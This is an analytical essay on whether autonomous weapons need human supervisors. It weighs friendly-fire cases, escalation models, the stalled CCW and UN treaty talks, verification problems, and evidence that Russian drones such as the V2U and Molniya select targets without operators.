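The need to hold someone responsible is a good argument against careless delegation, but it doesn't show that someone must be able to stop the weapon after launch. A court martial also comes too late to save people in an ambulance hit by mistake. The more direct argument for a supervisor is that they might notice the mistake in time to prevent the strike.

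### Judgment and the Khowst firefight

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes this case from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible.

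He concludes that software should inform such decisions but not make them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. In his account, software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He grants that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

This incident is a strange choice for defending human judgment, because a person was fully in the loop, with elite troops and several sources of information, and he got it wrong. Nobody can say what a machine would have done, but Ramos thinks that AI which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Deptula's point that machines do not tire is also relevant, since the platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. The incident is better evidence that several sources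 can agree and all be wrong. An unsupervised weapon that relied on the same reports might well have made the same mistake and fired sooner.

A supervisor is most useful when he knows something the weapon does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon makes 1,000 attacks and 50 are on the wrong target. A supervisor with his own view of the scene stops 25 of those 50, but he also wrongly calls off 2% of the 950 correct attacks, which loses 19. Supervision is then worth having if the harm of one mistaken attack is more than 19/25, or about three-quarters, of the value of one correct attack. If the supervisor sees only the picture that misled the weapon, he may stop just 5 of the 50 mistakes and still lose 19 correct attacks. In that case, supervision is worth having only if the harm of a mistaken attack is nearly four times the value of a correct one.

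Supervision could pass even the harder test in a village, where a mistake may kill a family and a success may destroy one truck. Passing would be more difficult if the target were a launcher about to fire at a city. The enemy's strength affects this comparison because each correct attack is worth more to a state that is losing, but whether the enemy supervises its own weapons has no direct effect.

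Better software would also change the result. If the weapon chose the wrong target only 5 times in 1,000, a supervisor who caught half of the mistakes would prevent two or three and lose about 20 correct attacks. Ramos expects the problem to last, at least in close combat, because he thinks judgment differs in kind from computation. He criticises Eric Schmidt and other defence leaders for treating it as temporary. His claim is hard to test in the abstract, but armed forces only need to know how often a particular weapon errs in a particular kind of place, and how many of those errors a supervisor would catch. The Khowst incident provides neither number. Doubts about reliability also led the AI company Anthropic to refuse to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

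### Friendly troops, bases and overflight

Mistaken attacks can also hit a state's own troops and its allies. On 12 June 2026, a week after the presidential memorandum on updating the Pentagon's directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this risk. Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict or revoke access, the use of bases, or permission to fly over their territory.

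An adversary would then have a motive to cause such an incident. It might, for example, place a false radar signal beside a bus station in a host country and wait for an American drone to attack. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how it was balancing it against speed. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

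Kendall worried about falling behind an unscrupulous adversary, but Gallego, in his letter, saw such an adversary as a reason for more control, because an enemy could exploit a weapon by sending it false signals if nobody is there to notice. This argument seems right but incomplete. Gallego was asking whether an assessment existed, and he cited no case of an enemy doing this. His concern was also wider than supervision. He objected to shortened testing, hasty fielding and anything that would curtail the judgment of commanders and operators, and a state could meet much of that objection with better tests and tighter limits on where weapons may go.

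Those who would loosen supervision can add that supervised systems have also killed friendly troops, and that the enemy can attack the supervisor's radio link or deceive the supervisor as well as the weapon. Their best reply to the argument from alliances is that allies also care about losing. A government that has been invaded may care more about whether American drones reach their targets than about whether someone is watching each one. But a government that only hosts an airfield or opens its airspace for somebody else's war has much less reason to tolerate accidents. The argument from alliances is therefore strongest before a war and in its early days, when the United States most needs permission to move its forces.

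### Escalation between two automated forces

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how such weapons could turn a crisis into a war that neither side wanted. In its scenario, two rivals have deployed swarms of drones close to each other. Each side's software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and evades or shoots. The other side's system detects this real movement or shot and responds, and the exchange continues. Engineers cannot test in advance how their own swarm will interact with the enemy's.

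Altmann and Sauer draw some of their evidence from commerce, including a case in April 2011 when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed computer trading played an essential part, share prices collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. A stock exchange can impose such a pause on all its traders, but no authority can impose one on two states. Altmann and Sauer also point to the false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, when people had between ten minutes and several hours to check the warnings and repeatedly found that they were mistaken.

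Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the escalation spiral depends on both sides having autonomous weapons. A state therefore has a reason to keep supervision even if its rival has dropped it, because restraint on one side may be enough to stop the spiral. Suppose each salvo provokes an average of 1.2 salvos in return. After a full exchange, one salvo has led to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the fighting grows. If supervisors on one side halve its response to 0.6, one salvo leads to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the fighting dies down even though the other side responds as before.

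However, supervisors have to act in time. A human on the loop does not delay the first shot. If the whole exchange takes two seconds, the supervisor learns about it afterwards, but can still prevent the next one or keep a skirmish between drones from spreading to missiles. Preventing the first shot would take a human in the loop or software limits that work like circuit breakers, but a swarm that pauses while the enemy's does not risks being destroyed.

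Horowitz's talk *When Speed Kills*, based on his 2019 article, also examined how speed and reduced human control could affect arms races, crises and escalation in wartime. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mostly about nuclear weapons, notes that a country afraid of losing a conventional war at machine speed might move to launching its missiles on warning, or authorize subordinates in advance to launch them. But he also argues that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work, so they have strong incentives not to hand full control to software they cannot validate. He thinks there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between these views in the nuclear case.

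The evidence about drones is not much better. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for instance, works through five imagined crises. The commercial cases show that automated systems can act in ways their owners did not intend, but the sellers and traders had far less incentive than an army to prevent it. Horowitz's reassurance is weaker for cheap drones than for nuclear missiles, because a commander who would never let software launch a missile may be willing to let it launch a drone.

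### If supervision means losing

Suppose Kendall was right and Work was wrong, and a state that keeps its supervisors faces defeat by one that has none. The argument from alliances then loses most of its force, because losing a base to the enemy is worse than angering the government that hosts it. The argument from judgment also weakens. Supervisors would prevent as many mistaken attacks as before, but each correct attack they delayed or called off might now contribute to losing the war.

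It is less clear whether the risk of escalation is a reason to keep supervision whatever adversaries do. Supervision may help prevent an accidental war, but that matters little once a deliberate one has begun. During a war, a nuclear-armed state that is losing quickly may be tempted to use its nuclear weapons. Dropping supervision could reduce that danger by preventing the rapid defeat, or increase it by making the fighting faster. Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, which suggests that the temptation would not be new.

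The legal duty has no exception for the losing side. But the law allows more expected civilian harm when an attack brings a greater military advantage, and destroying a target may bring a greater advantage when the enemy is close to breaking through. That can justify attacks that would be excessive in a quieter sector, but not weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Filler draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil but remain responsible for the wrong they do. A commander who dropped supervision to avoid conquest might be justified but would still be responsible for the resulting deaths.

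Another argument for supervision does not depend on military advantage. Filler reports the view that being killed by an algorithm is an indignity, because it turns a person into a data point and removes any human relationship between enemies. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on systematic killing, argues similarly that there are limits to how far people may systematise violence. Those who judge actions by their results reply that reducing the number of deaths matters more than how people die. People who accept the dignity argument can hold to it even in defeat, but it does not justify settling for a human on the loop, because a supervisor who merely fails to object has not chosen the person who dies. The argument implies that attacks on people require a human in the loop, but it gives no reason to oppose a ship's automatic defence against missiles. A government that adopted this rule when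 its adversaries did not would bear all of the military disadvantage, which helps to explain why many who hold the view want a ban that binds every side.

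## The case for binding limits on all sides, and whether they could be verified

A treaty would make both sides share the military burden of restraint. A side that observes a limit alone may abandon it after its first serious defeat. Supporters of a treaty can therefore share many of Frank Kendall's fears about unscrupulous adversaries, but they conclude that both sides should accept the same limits rather than drop them.

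UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric appealed to states in October 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating the appeal two years later, according to *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The public case is more humanitarian than strategic. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres told a weapons conference in November 2026 that even war has limits, and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The strategic argument is easier to find in the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons, which lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups among the dangers, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the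 campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

### Prohibited and regulated weapons

Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and let states use others under conditions. The ICRC wants to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It repeated this position after the November conference, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under the restrictions it described in 2021, states would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and would limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. They might also confine such weapons to areas without civilians, and would keep a supervisor with time to intervene and switch the weapon off.

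Under this scheme, a warship's automatic missile defence would remain legal but regulated. A loitering munition that hunts radars over an empty desert could also be legal if its operators limited its flight and could call it off. A drone that picks out soldiers by their appearance would be illegal. A human on the loop would probably not make it legal, because the drone would still attack a person nobody had chosen. The proposal is therefore stricter than a duty to supervise for attacks on people.

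The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC defines these as weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which may include weapons with software that keeps learning during use. But anyone who sends an autonomous weapon into a search area knows only partly what it will encounter there. Negotiators would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much and who measures it, and states tend to keep their weapons tests secret.

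### Talks under a consensus rule

Most of the diplomacy has happened under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a text. They last adopted a protocol against a new type of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995. They began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts.

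The group's 2023 mandate was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), so delegates could draft for three years without settling the main disagreement, which was whether the result would bind anyone. The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Because of the word "can", the definition depends on what a weapon is able to do, not on how its owner uses it. A drone with supervised and unsupervised modes would seem to be covered even if its owner never switched the unsupervised mode on.

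Delegates found it harder to agree on the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes September 2025 debates over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, and by March 2026 campaigners counted more than 70 such states. But in March the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

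The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN (2026) meeting transcript. According to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement probably came closer than anything else in the draft to keeping a human in the loop.

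### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) reported that the first resolution on autonomous weapons stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns they raise. The next resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete their draft with a view to negotiating, and in October 2026, 163 states on the committee voted to call for negotiations.

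| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali and Russia; also Niger in committee |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Russia and the United States, among others |

Russia explained its 2023 vote by saying the text sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the UN's *First Committee Report 2023*. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it also joined Russia in opposing two other 2025 resolutions on military AI. One concerned the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had thought that even unverifiable promises might help in that area.

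A vote for these resolutions does not commit a government to a binding treaty. Britain, France and Germany voted for the first of them, but in Geneva in November 2026 all three argued for a non-binding agreement.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Geneva conference was the CCW parties' chance to start negotiating a treaty based on the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. A less ambitious plan, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had majority support early in the week.

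Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how delegates weakened this plan to win over the two countries. By Friday afternoon, the protocol had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

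The parties now have two years to work out an instrument by consensus, and the expert group may recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said binding rules were still possible, while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that a binding protocol remains formally possible, but any party can block one in 2028, as Russia blocked negotiations in 2026, so adoption is unlikely unless the main opponents change their minds.

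Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in that treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. But it would bind only the states that joined. If the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, it would do little to help a military planner worried about one of their armies, although it might stigmatise autonomous weapons and make companies in member states reluctant to supply parts.

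### What the major powers say they would accept

The United States holds that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons, and it prefers non-binding rules. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it revised the text that November. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems rigorously and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. Most of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration does not require anyone to watch a particular attack, and it has no means of checking compliance. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but not Russia, China or India. It may make allied practice more alike without restraining the adversaries that Kendall and Robert Work had in mind.

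In Geneva, the United States proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. It also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. The Guardian's diplomatic sources said that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept and that Russia was deliberately stalling.

Like the United States, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. According to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, Russia also delayed the discussions by demanding, at the start of the conference, limits on the participation of EU representatives and non-governmental organisations. It is easy to see why Russia is loyal to the CCW, since the consensus rule lets it take part in the talks and block any outcome.

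China looks more willing, and the Guardian counted it among the states open to a new protocol. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. How much it would give up depends on how it defines an unacceptable weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group describes one that is lethal, acts without human intervention or control during its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

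On the natural reading, a weapon would be banned only if it had all five features. A drone that attacks only tanks would be allowed even if nobody could recall it, because it doesn't kill regardless of target. A swarm that chose its own victims but obeyed a stop command would also be allowed. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five features, since it might attack his own troops and he could not switch it off. China and other countries would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. Elsewhere, the paper sets a stricter standard, saying that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The tank-hunting drone that nobody can recall therefore seems to be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and a protocol would have to settle its status.

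India regards a binding treaty as premature and wants discussion to stay in the CCW. It has also warned against widening the technological gap between states. It presumably does not want others to set the rules before its industry catches up with China's.

The position of the larger US allies is less clear. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also reported that European and NATO states were willing to accept a protocol. Perhaps some of them would join a binding agreement but not push for one.

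### Two drones with the same parts

Suppose every major power signed a treaty requiring a human on the loop. Two drones come off the same production line with the same camera, processor, radio and warhead. One sends its operator a picture of the target, waits ten seconds for an objection, and turns back if the radio link fails. The other attacks whether or not it has a link. An inspector who took both apart would find identical parts, because the difference is in a few lines of software or a single setting.

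Reading the software would be of limited help. Inspectors would have to confirm that the version they read was also installed on thousands of drones in storage, and a technician could load a different one the night before an attack. By contrast, a state needs months to build missile silos, and satellites can photograph them. The NSCAI doubted that states would open their weapons' code to inspectors. States have a good reason to refuse, because anyone who knows exactly how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to hide a tank from it or make a bus look like one.

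In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking records of attacks instead of inspecting weapons. Each state would keep a sealed log of every engagement, showing what the operator saw and did. It would keep the log secret but deposit a hash, a short code calculated from the log, with a treaty organisation. If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the log and recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the deposit.

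The match would not show that the log was true when it was written. Software could write "operator approved" into every record, and a state could choose not to record attacks it wanted to hide. A drone whose link is jammed cannot send its log home, and it destroys the log when it explodes, so records would be missing for many of the attacks most likely to have been unsupervised. Logs would probably work best inside an armed force that wanted to know whether its own crews were following the rules.

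Inspectors could also investigate after an incident, such as a drone strike on a bus, by collecting wreckage, recorded radio traffic and witness statements. A surviving chip might show that the drone could choose a target by itself, but not that it did so in that strike. Even if inspectors proved that it did, the state responsible could call it a malfunction. Inspectors would also need access to the site, which one of the warring sides would control. A standing international commission for investigating serious violations of the law of armed conflict has existed since 1991, but it can act only with the consent of the states involved. Russia withdrew its general consent in 2019, and the United States, China and India never gave theirs.

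A treaty could instead limit features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's range, warhead size, flight time or targets. A drone with a ten-minute battery cannot search a valley for two hours, whatever its software. Physical limits like this are fairly hard to cheat on, and they reduce the harm a weapon can do even if nobody is supervising it.

But a weapon's visible features do not show whether anyone was supervising it. Under a ban on autonomous attacks on people, observers might be able to tell from a soldier's body that a small drone killed him, but not whether a person was piloting it. A limit they could check by looking would have to cover piloted drones as well, so the limits that are easiest to verify also require states to give up the most. Armies that depend on piloted drones would be unlikely to agree to such a limit.

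### Restraint when cheating takes time to detect

Suppose now that the two rivals repeat the one-round game, perhaps every six months, with the first set of values. A state gets T = 5 when it alone drops supervision, R = 3 when both keep it and P = 1 when both drop it. Both begin by supervising. If either discovers that the other has cheated, both drop supervision for good.

Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round, between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.8, a benefit in the next round counts for 80% of the same benefit now, because the state is impatient or the rivalry may end first. A state that keeps supervising gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If its rival detects cheating after one round, a state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Supervising is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w*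 must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4, or 0.5.

If cheating takes four rounds to detect, the cheating state gets 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment begins. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*⁴) + *w*⁴, so *w*⁴ must be at least 0.5 and *w* at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84. A state with a weight of 0.8 would keep the agreement if detection took one round, because supervising is worth 15 to it and cheating is worth 9. A four-round delay raises the value of cheating to about 16.8, so the state would cheat. If detection takes ten rounds, the threshold for *w* rises to about 0.93.

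Even inconclusive logs and inspections could therefore be useful if they shortened the delay enough. But treating every suspicious incident as cheating would be unsafe, because a state could stop supervising its own weapons in response to a malfunction and so end the agreement by mistake. Waiting for a pattern of incidents reduces that risk but lengthens the delay, which raises the threshold.

War makes the agreement harder to sustain. A government that expects to fall within months puts little weight on later rounds, and if that weight is below 0.5, the agreement fails even with the fastest detection in this model. Threatening to respond in kind may also be unlawful, because a ban on unsupervised attacks on people would probably be a humanitarian rule that a state must keep even after the other side breaks it. The victim could not leave quickly either, since withdrawal from the CCW takes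 a year, and a party that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting is over. States would have to punish cheating by other means, such as sanctions or arms for the victim, which a cheat might fear less.

All this assumes that a state gains by cheating. With the second set of values, a state has no reason to cheat while it believes that its rival is supervising, so an agreement could help even without inspectors, by making that belief more common. China's category of unacceptable weapons is an easy case of this kind, because few states would want such weapons whatever their rivals did. An agreement is harder to sustain for a drone that fights better without its supervisor, and the difficulty grows with the drone's advantage. In the first set of values, for example, reducing the value of being the only state to drop supervision from 5 to 4 would lower the threshold with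 a four-round delay from 0.84 to about 0.76.

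## Whether adversaries field weapons with less human control

Robert Work and Frank Kendall had little evidence for their prediction that adversaries would let machines decide when to fire. Investigators now have wreckage, onboard computers, some software and a lot of footage, nearly all of it from the war in Ukraine. This material makes it likely that Russia has used drones that choose their own targets with nobody able to stop them. There is much less evidence about China, Iran and armed groups, and several well-known claims are about what a weapon could do rather than what it did.

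### What would count as evidence

The premise that adversaries don't supervise their autonomous weapons combines two claims, that a machine chose the target and that no person could stop the attack. The basic Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch. Usually nobody can call it back, but it is no more autonomous than a cruise missile. A warship's automatic missile defence chooses its own targets, but a supervisor can stop it. So finding that a weapon has no radio, or that it has target-recognition software, isn't enough to prove both claims.

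Terminal guidance causes most of the confusion. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* distinguishes drones that use machine learning for tasks such as tracking, but still need an operator to identify the target, from drones that identify and select targets themselves. The two can look the same on video. A box appears around a truck, the truck gets larger until the picture cuts out, and the viewer can't tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

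| Finding | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A maker's or official's description | What the designers want, or want buyers to believe | Whether the function works and crews use it |
| Camera and AI computer in the wreckage | The drone could run vision software | Whether the software navigates, tracks a chosen target or chooses one |
| No radio, antenna or control cable | Nobody could stop the drone after launch | Whether it searched for a target or flew to a fixed point |
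| Target-recognition software | Which objects the drone could pick out | Whether the crew had switched that function on |
| Video of the attack | The flight path and the object hit | Who chose the object |
| Mission settings, orders or crew testimony | How the crew used the weapon that day | Whether the record or the witness is truthful |

Manufacturers' claims are the least trustworthy evidence of which autonomous weapons adversaries have fielded. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that the Russian company Kronshtadt announced in 2021 that its Grom combat drone would command a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. In 2023 Kronshtadt hired another firm to write swarm software, and in 2024 the Grom was still in development. Ukrainian specialists who opened the company's existing Orion drones did not find the kind of computer that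 onboard AI usually needs. CSIS found no sign that Kronshtadt's swarm had ever flown in combat.

Hardware is better evidence, but it is easy to overinterpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recovered drone has a 10% chance before inspection of having been set to choose its own target. All such drones need a camera and an AI computer, but suppose 60% of other drones also carry them, for navigation or terminal guidance. Finding the computer then raises the chance to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60), about 16%. Now suppose that all drones set to choose their own targets, but just 5% of the others, combine an AI computer with no means of contacting an operator. Finding that combination raises the chance to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), about 69%. In this example, the lack of a link to an operator raises the chance much more than the computer does, although it proves nothing on its own.

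Operator logs and video would be the best evidence of how much human control a strike had, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave neither. The less supervision a strike had, the less proof of that is likely to survive. A lack of proof is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and the claim that adversaries field weapons with less human control is hard to prove or rebut.

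### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the most famous case of an autonomous attack, a statement about what a weapon could do turned into a story about a killing. In March 2020 Libya's Turkish-backed Government of National Accord launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A year later the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, described the campaign in a report to the Security Council.

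According to the panel's report, United Nations (2021), convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that the systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

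The passage does not establish that a robot hunted down and killed people by itself, though many journalists read it that way. Because of the "or", it is unclear which attacks involved a Kargu-2 and which involved a remotely piloted aircraft. "Programmed to attack" without a link describes how the weapon could operate. The panel did not say that any particular Kargu-2 was out of contact when it struck, and it named no victim of such a strike. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator carries out the attack, though it has an interest in saying so.

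In *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, Sheehan (2025) calls the Libyan episode one of the first instances of autonomous targeting in combat, but also says there was not enough evidence to be certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone. The second statement is safer, because nobody has established publicly whether the autonomous mode was on, whether an operator was watching, or whether the drones hit people, vehicles or nothing.

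The panel did document the transfer of the Kargu-2. It identified the weapon in Libya in May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for breaking the embargo. The same table of violations lists an Israeli-made Harpy, identified that April, with no supplier named. The Harpy had been able to find and destroy radars by itself for decades, so it deserves as much attention as the Kargu-2 in determining when such weapons reached Libya's civil war.

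### Russia

Russian policy documents set out ambitious plans for military AI but few public limits on it. Vladimir Putin told his Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025 that AI would define the future of weapons development, according to CSIS. A draft law on AI that the government published in March 2026 explicitly exempts defence and security. Sheehan cites an older plan to "roboticize" 30% of Russia's combat power by 2030. Outsiders can't point to a Russian rule against unsupervised attack, though none of this amounts to a doctrine of it.

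Most Russian AI drones still attack targets that a person has chosen. The Lancet, a loitering munition, usually receives a target identified at a ground station from a separate reconnaissance drone's video. One Lancet operator described switching on a terminal guidance aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Some observers saw reports of Lancets hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones as a sign of a move towards supervised autonomy, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

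The Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft whose simplest version reportedly cost about $300, has a cruder version of the same function. Its operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a moving, high-contrast shape without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues toward the target. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets in September 2025, so they were using machine vision on a large scale well before they had shown much sign of letting software choose targets.

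Ukraine's defence intelligence said in June 2025 that the key feature of Russia's V2U strike drone was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI software, and navigates by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. But the early V2U also had a modem for mobile-phone networks, and an operator could use a Ukrainian SIM card to take over and fly it by its camera, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Calibre Defence cautioned at the time, in *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, that it was unclear what the drone had been trained to attack.

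In the V2U's best-known attack, in May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route when they detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together near a market in the town of Velykyi Burluk. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones. But *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) attributes the account to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, and Ukrainian intelligence did not address swarming. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained modems, so operators might have redirected the drones in May, or at least watched them. The theory that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings is also an inference from pictures, as CSIS acknowledges.

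V2U examples from October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, which is the strongest reason to think that Russia has dropped supervision. The missing modem matters so much only because the V2U also reportedly runs a neural network for recognising vehicles, infrastructure and people. Without that software, the drone could simply be flying to a fixed point. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems right. The number of V2Us flown without modems is unknown. Sheehan cites a Ukrainian estimate from mid-2025 of 30 to 50 V2Us a day, which would be 900 to 1,500 a month and more than the Lancet, but the drones still had modems then.

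The most detailed evidence comes from a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone heading for a gas station hit a wall and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the grounds for this. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Wrecks from these attacks had cameras and Jetson computers but no antennas. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of objects it was trained to attack.

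This evidence covers nearly every row of the table except the last. Its main weakness is that almost all of it comes through Ukrainian officials and experts, who have the best access to Russian wreckage but also strong reason to stress Russian recklessness. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed their identity. The report does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, and outsiders have not published an analysis of that drone's code.

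Even if every detail is correct, a person still chose the gas station. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named gas station are a "specific target group" under the US directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The argument isn't absurd, but it weakens the more freely the drone can choose within the area. Whether or not the drone counts as semi-autonomous, nobody could have called off the attack when people came into view. Russia seems to have been aiming at civilian objects deliberately, so having a person choose the gas station did nothing to protect civilians, and a supervisor working for the same commanders might not have objected.

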